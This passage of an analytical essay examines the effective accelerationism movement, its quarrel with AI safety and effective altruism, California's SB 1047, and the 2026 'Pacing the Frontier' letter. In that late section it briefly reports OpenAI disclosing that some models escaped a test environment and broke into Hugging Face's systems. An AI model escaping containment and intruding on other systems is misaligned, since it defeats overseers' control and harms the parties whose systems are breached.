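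She points instead to the backlash against the technology industry in the 2010s. For years founders had enjoyed flattering press coverage and thought that they were improving the world. Complaints about rising rents in San Francisco and phones' effect on attention were easy to dismiss until 2016, when politicians partly blamed technology companies for Donald Trump's election. The industry lost its confidence and split into factions. Some people, such as the former Google employee Tristan Harris, became critics of social media. Others joined the New Right, or took up "progress studies", which asks why growth and invention have slowed and how to revive them. Tan became heavily involved in San Francisco politics. She says e/acc appealed to people in several of these factions because its founders told them that building things was honourable.

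Jezos's remarks support her. In a Space after the one with Andreessen, he said that engineers at big companies suffered from "self-hatred" because everyone around them told them they were bad, and that he had wanted "an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes". That appeal doesn't depend on a pause, and it explains better than the letter does why the movement interested a co-founder of a note-taking company and a man who invests in science.

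The backlash was six years old by the time e/acc had a name, so it can explain who was ready to join but not why they joined in 2023. Asparouhova herself explains part of the timing. Venture funding had crashed from its peak, the best years for software start-ups seemed to be over, and AI arrived as what she calls "a critical morale boost". Jezos had argued similarly in *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* that companies had let their cultures decay while money was plentiful and that the downturn was now favouring tougher ones.

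The line between technologists inside and outside AI was also less clear than Asparouhova suggests. Notion, co-founded by Chris Prucha, and Intercom, co-founded by Ciaran Lee, had both announced products built on large language models by mid-March 2023. Neither trained models on the scale of GPT-4, but both stood to gain from better ones, so a pause would have affected them a little. Asparouhova, who considers the new mood in the industry "long overdue", names only a handful of adopters and doesn't estimate how many of the rest worked on AI.

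The backlash and the letter could have worked together. Someone who had heard for six years that the industry was harmful, and then saw its own celebrities ask it to stop, might well have lost patience and put "e/acc" after his name. In that case the letter triggered a reaction caused by resentment, and the extinction statement or Altman's dismissal might have triggered it just as well.

### What is left of the three claims

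The letter did not create e/acc. The movement's founders announced it ten months before the Institute published anything about a pause.

The letter probably made e/acc grow somewhat faster than it would have otherwise, since it gave supporters a clear proposal to attack and such a public quarrel likely brought in at least a few people. The claim that the letter drove the growth is much stronger, and the main support for it is that the growth came after the letter. The growth also came after ChatGPT and GPT-4. The label became conspicuous months after the letter, around the time that famous investors adopted it, and the heaviest publicity followed the OpenAI crisis and the Forbes article. On present evidence, ChatGPT and the investors both deserve more of the credit than the letter, but a weekly count of tagged profiles that jumped in the first half of April would overturn that ranking.

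Whether the letter gave e/acc its identity doesn't depend on these numbers. Jezos and bayeslord already opposed the "anti-AGI factions of EA" in July 2022, so the letter did not give them their first opponent. It may still have made opposing those factions more important to them than energy or economic growth, but only what they and their supporters wrote can show whether it did.

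## Was e/acc mainly a movement against AI safety?

Asparouhova made the shortest case that e/acc was mainly a movement against AI safety. She wrote in The New Atlantis that it might not be sure what it was for but "does know what it's against", and named AI safety and effective altruism as two of its chief adversaries. She liked the movement, so she didn't mean this as an insult.

### A common enemy

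Jezos called e/acc a "meta philosophy", which commits its supporters to very little. Asparouhova quotes an anonymous supporter who tells people to build a family, a start-up, a spaceship, a robot or a better energy policy, and adds, "just build". That advice is too general to show supporters what to think of a particular law. People who share so little doctrine may find it easier to recognise one another by what they reject.

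Ruby Justice Thelot's remark about a common enemy points to the same conclusion, but it was about labels in the technology world generally. Thelot compared them to the college names that students put in their profiles to show that they belong to something admirable. Santiago Cortés, who reported the remark, was the one who identified e/acc's enemy as "doomers and safetycels".

Jason Crawford runs the Roots of Progress, an organisation that promotes the study of technological progress. In *Neither EA nor e/acc is what we need to build the future*, written soon after the OpenAI crisis, he called e/acc a meme rather than a philosophy because he found little in it beyond "memes and vibes". He loved the vibe, which he thought bold and ambitious. He saw it as an understandable backlash against effective altruism, which had produced Sam Bankman-Fried and a constant sense of doom that he found exhausting.

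Crawford was wrong, strictly speaking, because the founders had published a theory in July 2022. But if Crawford, who promotes technological progress for a living, hadn't noticed the theory, it can't have done much to unite e/acc's supporters. The founders' own account also supports the view that e/acc was mainly a movement against AI safety, since Jezos said that he and his friends "bonded" over mocking effective altruists and AI safety.

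In 2019 the economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, called for a "science of progress", or progress studies. They wanted much of what e/acc later wanted, including faster growth and more invention. Their followers set up a think tank in Washington that works with the National Science Foundation on better ways to fund research. But they never had an opponent as vivid as the doomers, and no tag of theirs spread through Twitter profiles as "e/acc" did. The two movements differed in other ways, including e/acc's much better jokes, so the comparison can only suggest that having an enemy helped e/acc spread, whatever its founders believed.

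### A movement with other aims

One argument that e/acc was not mainly a movement against AI safety is that its founders' 2022 account of energy, markets and control predates the pause letter and is mostly about other subjects. Truthdig also quotes Verdon's view that "stagnation is far more dangerous than growth", which someone could believe without having heard of Yudkowsky.

Jezos had personal reasons to dislike bureaucracy. According to The New Atlantis, he left his job at a large technology company after three years, disgusted by colleagues who cared more about status than about making things. He sold his car, moved in with his parents, borrowed money to start a company, and filled his home with $100,000 worth of graphics chips. E/acc supporters called people who stayed in such jobs for the salary "wagies". The label didn't depend on a person's views about extinction, and it could apply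 to people building AI.

The founders also denied opposing research on making AI safe, which bayeslord praised as "reliability engineering". Verdon said in a 2023 interview that effective altruism and e/acc "align on quite a few things" because both cared about civilisation. He and a colleague wrote that the loss of consciousness in the universe would be "the absolute worst outcome", and that advancing technology makes such a loss easier to bring about.

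These statements are a good reason to distinguish research on safe AI from public campaigns to slow AI down. E/acc's founders opposed the campaigns. But "reliability engineering", which tries to prevent a system from failing at its task, covers only part of what the researchers were worried about. Alignment researchers also worry about a system that reliably pursues the wrong goal, which would become more dangerous as it became more dependable. Verdon put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at "zero or near zero". Someone who believes that can sincerely want AI to work well and still think that most safety researchers are wasting their time.

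### If nobody had asked for a slowdown

If AI had developed as it did but nobody had argued for slowing it down, e/acc supporters would still have wanted to use more energy and spread into space, and they would still have complained about large companies. Nuclear regulators, planning committees and advocates of degrowth would have given them plenty to object to, and they could have called all of these opponents "decels".

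If nobody had worried about dangerous AI, e/acc's support for open-source AI would probably have survived in a weaker form. Programmers were already fighting restrictions on their code in the 1990s, and AI companies have commercial reasons to keep their best models to themselves. But the founders feared licences largely because of what safety advocates might persuade governments to do. Accelerationists also responded to safety concerns by arguing that the best protection against one dangerous AI would be a thousand good ones. Torres compares this argument in Truthdig to the National Rifle Association's claim about good guys with guns.

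Without the dispute over AI safety, "doomer" would have kept its older meanings, and the neural network on the "Come and Take It" flag would have made little sense. Bayeslord would not have needed to say he approved of reliability work, because nobody would have accused him of opposing it. The name "effective accelerationism" could have survived as a joke about earnest philanthropists, but the founders said they targeted effective altruism because it was popular and they disliked its plans for AI.

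Without its opposition to AI safety, e/acc would have kept most of its programme but lost much of the conversation. The remaining ideas weren't unique to e/acc either. Progress studies advocates wanted growth, and libertarians had disliked regulators for generations. Even e/acc's opponents shared much of its grandest vision, about energy and the stars.

### The outsiders' readings

Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist who now attacks the movement, calls the quarrel between e/acc and longtermism a "family dispute". In Truthdig, Torres imagines a map of ideologies five feet square, with the two camps about an inch apart and AI ethics about three feet from both. Both camps want a huge population in space, and both accept that machines may carry intelligence there. An appendix to Toby Ord's *The Precipice* extends the Kardashev scale to a civilisation using the energy of the whole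 universe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, was founded to speed up AI.

Verdon had tried to separate himself from these people by writing that e/acc, unlike transhumanism, had no particular loyalty to biological life. Torres answers that most transhumanists don't either. Some people on the other side also see the resemblance. When someone asked for a version of e/acc that made exceptions for nuclear weapons, bioweapons, AI warfare and authoritarian surveillance, Rob Bensinger of the Institute replied that the word for it was "doomer". Emmett Shear, OpenAI's interim chief executive during the crisis, called himself a doomer who was "basically e/acc on literally everything" except building human-level AI.

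A good reply to Torres is that two camps can share a goal and still disagree sharply about whether AI development is heading for catastrophe, and the shared goal doesn't help anyone decide whether to pause. The camps' goals also differ. Longtermists want more of what makes lives good, while Verdon's measure is energy use, and a lifeless machine can use energy as well as a happy person can. Torres's Truthdig article acknowledges both differences but gives them less weight than the similarities.

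If Torres is even half right, though, the resemblance helps to settle whether e/acc was mainly against AI safety. E/acc's founders wrote mostly about growth, space and energy, but supporters differed from Bensinger and Shear over AI, not over those subjects. In that sense, opposition to AI safety advocacy was the main part of e/acc as an identity, even though it was only one part of the founders' beliefs.

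Molly White thought the beliefs hardly mattered. In Citation Needed, she argued that both movements gave the industry thin philosophical cover for its old desire for money and freedom from rules, and could justify almost anything a supporter wanted to do. She noted that Silicon Valley philosophies tend to approve of their followers becoming extremely rich. She thought Andreessen wanted to return to the time when people admired founders without question, before workers began to organise, legislators grew suspicious, and his firm's cryptocurrency investments damaged its reputation.

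White's reading explains Andreessen better than it explains the founders, who were talking to a handful of people at three in the morning when e/acc had nothing to offer investors. Verdon later had a company whose interests matched his opinions, but many supporters had no such stake. White's reading also implies that AI safety was not the movement's real target, since a businessman who simply dislikes rules would object just as much to rules about privacy or cryptocurrency and would treat AI safety advocates as one nuisance among several. The list of enemies in Andreessen's manifesto seems to fit that description.

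Earlier accelerationists had a different complaint about e/acc. The blogger at Xenogothic, who still calls himself an accelerationist, dismissed it as neoliberal optimism about markets under a new name. He came to the subject through the critic Mark Fisher, who wanted to speed up the desires that capitalism creates and cannot satisfy, so that people would demand something beyond it. The blogger found it embarrassing that e/acc's supporters do not want to move beyond capitalism.

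Garry Tan accepted most of this description. Replying to a YouTube video about accelerationism, he said that he was a moderate Democrat, that e/acc was "nonpartisan", and that technological optimism was its core. Xenogothic took this as an admission that e/acc was accelerationism for centrists. Neither of them treats AI safety as important to what e/acc is, and because they agree on little else, this is some evidence that the movement was not mainly about AI safety. But Tan was defending e/acc's reputation to a general audience, and he may have emphasized optimism because it was more appealing than a feud.

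### People who refused to choose

On 27 November 2023, days after Altman returned to OpenAI, Vitalik Buterin argued for d/acc in his essay "My techno-optimism". He agreed with accelerationists that delaying most technologies leads to deaths, but he thought AI was different because it might become cleverer than people and replace them as the dominant species. He therefore asked whether each technology makes attack or defence easier. Locks and vaccines favour the defender, but a new virus favours the attacker, who has to succeed only once while everybody else has to be protected. The defensive technologies he wanted to speed up included vaccines, secure software, air filters that remove germs, and tools that help readers judge whether a claim is true.

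His question directly challenges the idea that a thousand good AIs can restrain a bad one. If AI mostly helps defenders, the idea works. If it helps someone design a disease, a thousand good ones might identify the disease quickly and still be too late. Nobody can settle this in general, because the answer may differ between computer security and biology. Buterin's critics could add that many technologies help both attackers and defenders, since the knowledge needed to make a vaccine also helps someone make a virus.

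Buterin presented d/acc to accelerationists as a more selective kind of e/acc, and to effective altruists as a new name for their own idea of developing protective technologies first. Both descriptions are fair, which supports Torres's claim that the camps are close and suggests that a supporter could keep e/acc's enthusiasm for building while taking existential risk seriously.

Crawford rejected the choice for another reason. He argued that safety is part of progress, because one of the best things about an advanced society is that fewer people die in accidents and disasters. In his view, engineers and good institutions have to create safety as they create anything else. He favored "solutionism", the belief that problems are real and people can solve them, over both gloom and what he called "damn the torpedos" optimism. He also thought a public already nervous about technology would never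 accept a careless attitude.

Crawford may have been unfair to OpenAI's directors, whose decision he attributed to concerns about AI safety. He added a note saying that he might have misread the affair but that his argument about e/acc didn't depend on it. A more serious objection is that AI safety advocates also think people can solve the problem. They want to know what should happen if the technology arrives before the solution, which "solutionism" doesn't address.

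### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047. The bill would have required companies that spent more than $100 million training a very large model to write safety plans and be able to shut the model down. It would also have exposed them to lawsuits if the model caused mass casualties or comparable damage. One of the bill's sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the group that had organised the extinction statement. If e/acc's quarrel was mainly with AI safety advocates, we would expect its supporters to have fought this bill.

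Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, the firms of e/acc's two most famous supporters, campaigned against the bill, as expected. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li also opposed it, without calling themselves e/acc. Their main objection concerned open models. A company can switch off a model on its own computers but not the copies that other people have downloaded, and start-ups feared that companies would stop releasing models to avoid the risk. Wiener amended the bill so that the shutdown rule covered only models still under the developer's control. Musk, who had signed the pause letter, supported the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone was using them for something dangerous.

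In July, during that campaign, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) declared in *The Little Tech Agenda* that bad government policies were now the greatest threat to start-ups. They wanted voters to treat American supremacy in technology as a political issue as important as any other. They endorsed Donald Trump the same month, citing, among other reasons, rules on cryptocurrency and a proposed tax on investors' unrealized gains. AI regulation was one of many reasons they gave, much as it was one of many concerns in Andreessen's manifesto.

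The arguments about open models continued after SB 1047. In the summer of 2026 two members of Congress, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would create federal safety rules for the largest AI developers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, complained in *AI #179 Part 2* that the first analysis he saw conceded the bill did not "kill open source" but still called it awful because a regulator might later move the thresholds. He thought this repeated the SB 1047 dispute, and that no law could both deal with catastrophic risks and guarantee that anyone may release any model. He is right that those goals conflict, but his opponents have a point about thresholds, which can cover more developers over time even if nobody moves them. Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations probably covered no model in 2023, and within two years it covered several.

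### Washington's quarrel with effective altruism

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. That July his administration published an AI plan that favoured fewer rules, open models, more data centres and more electricity to run them, most of which matched e/acc views. But the government also raised tariffs, cut research grants and halted work on offshore wind farms, which led 404 Media to write in a headline that the technology industry had got a "decel president". People who joined e/acc for growth and energy had much more reason to be disappointed than those who joined to defeat AI safety advocates.

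Trump administration officials also criticised effective altruism, the movement's favourite opponent. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic, an AI company with many links to effective altruism, of frightening people to get rules that would suit it. Andreessen had made the same argument about "bootleggers". In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, accused the company of hiding behind the rhetoric of effective altruism.

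That dispute had nothing to do with pausing AI. A company could build AI as fast as possible and still refuse to help with surveillance. In March 2023 bayeslord had said that he feared a panopticon more than anything, so by his standards Anthropic's refusal should have been welcome. "Effective altruist" seems to have become a label for unwelcome scruples, much as "decel" had for unwelcome delays.

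### When the labs asked for a slower pace

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. A week later more than 1,000 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to deliberately slow the most advanced work.

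The signatories avoided the mistakes of 2023, perhaps by learning from them. The pause letter had asked for an immediate halt of a set length, and critics could attack both the timing and the length. The employees asked only for the means to slow down later. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz reports that many opponents ignored this distinction, much as some had confused the pause letter with Yudkowsky's plan. He also quotes a 28 July count of 546 signatories from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google. That was about 4% of the three companies' staff, and nearly 10% of Anthropic's. This small minority included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed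 the idea.

Two of the signatories are more relevant to e/acc. One was roon, an OpenAI employee who had long been a popular pseudonymous poster in the part of Twitter where e/acc grew up. The other was Dean Ball, who had argued against SB 1047 and helped write Trump's AI plan before joining OpenAI. Ball said he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be "negligent". E/acc has no officials, so neither signatory formally represented it. But Ball at least had opposed the safety advocates' laws for reasons that accelerationists shared, and he evidently thought he could hold those views and still support preparing for a slowdown.

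On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the companies were "gambling with our lives". Four days later Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposing independent evaluators inside the companies, then coordination between them, then some agreement with other countries, including China. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* quotes him on what had changed since 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. Here he concedes something to the pause letter's opponents, who had said that the models of the time weren't dangerous. Altman agreed with Amodei, and Musk wrote, "Dario is right."

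How Verdon and Andreessen responded to the letter or the essay is poorly documented, but the people and organisations around them left a clearer record. ynet's *אחרי סוף השבוע המטורף* ("After the Crazy Weekend") reports a suspicion outside the government that the largest companies wanted to write their own rules, shut out small rivals and squeeze out open models. It introduces Joe Lonsdale, who had titled his interview with Verdon "Accelerate or Die!", in connection with this suspicion. Sacks told the companies that if they wanted to slow down, they should do so without asking permission, because asking for a legal framework first could look like extortion.

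Sacks's challenge was reasonable, and Altman partly met it. He said that companies could begin on safety without waiting for a law or an exemption from antitrust rules, and OpenAI had already paused some of its training for two weeks. But one company's pause doesn't stop its competitors. The Irish Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that the companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed to pause together, so a legal framework might serve a purpose other than profit. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported the evaluators while insisting that open models must thrive and that a handful of organisations must not control the process. He therefore supported both evaluation and open models, which accelerationists had said were in conflict.

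Much of the response was about people. The Washington Free Beacon's editorial *Hey Dario* (2026) called Amodei "the effective altruist" and perhaps the most annoying chief executive in the country. Tyler Johnston, a critic of the AI companies, collected more than 10,000 posts for *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026) and sorted them into nine lines of attack. These included claims that effective altruism was a "doomer cult" and that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary, attempts to tie AI safety to the "woke left", and attacks on METR, an organisation that tests AI models. All nine became much more common right after Coxon's resignation.

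Johnston found that many of the busiest accounts had links to the White House, to political groups funded by the industry or to Andreessen Horowitz. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's slogan, "Americanism, not effective altruism". He also found critics with no known ties to the industry, including some on the left. He chose accounts by searching for attacks on safety advocates, so his figures can't show what else those accounts cared about. His evidence on timing is better. Complaints that had been around for years multiplied within days of a prominent call for caution, as we would expect if e/acc needed an enemy.

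Johnston calls these people the "tech right", and few of them resemble Tan's nonpartisan centrists. They used insults familiar from the founders' Spaces but no longer talked about thermodynamics, so someone who first encountered accelerationism that September might never have learned that it had a theory of the universe.

The theory didn't require this hostility. On 22 September 2026, the writer Venkatesh Rao argued for pacing from the accelerationists' side in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*. Its subtitle, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapts a military saying about doing a job carefully to avoid having to do it twice.
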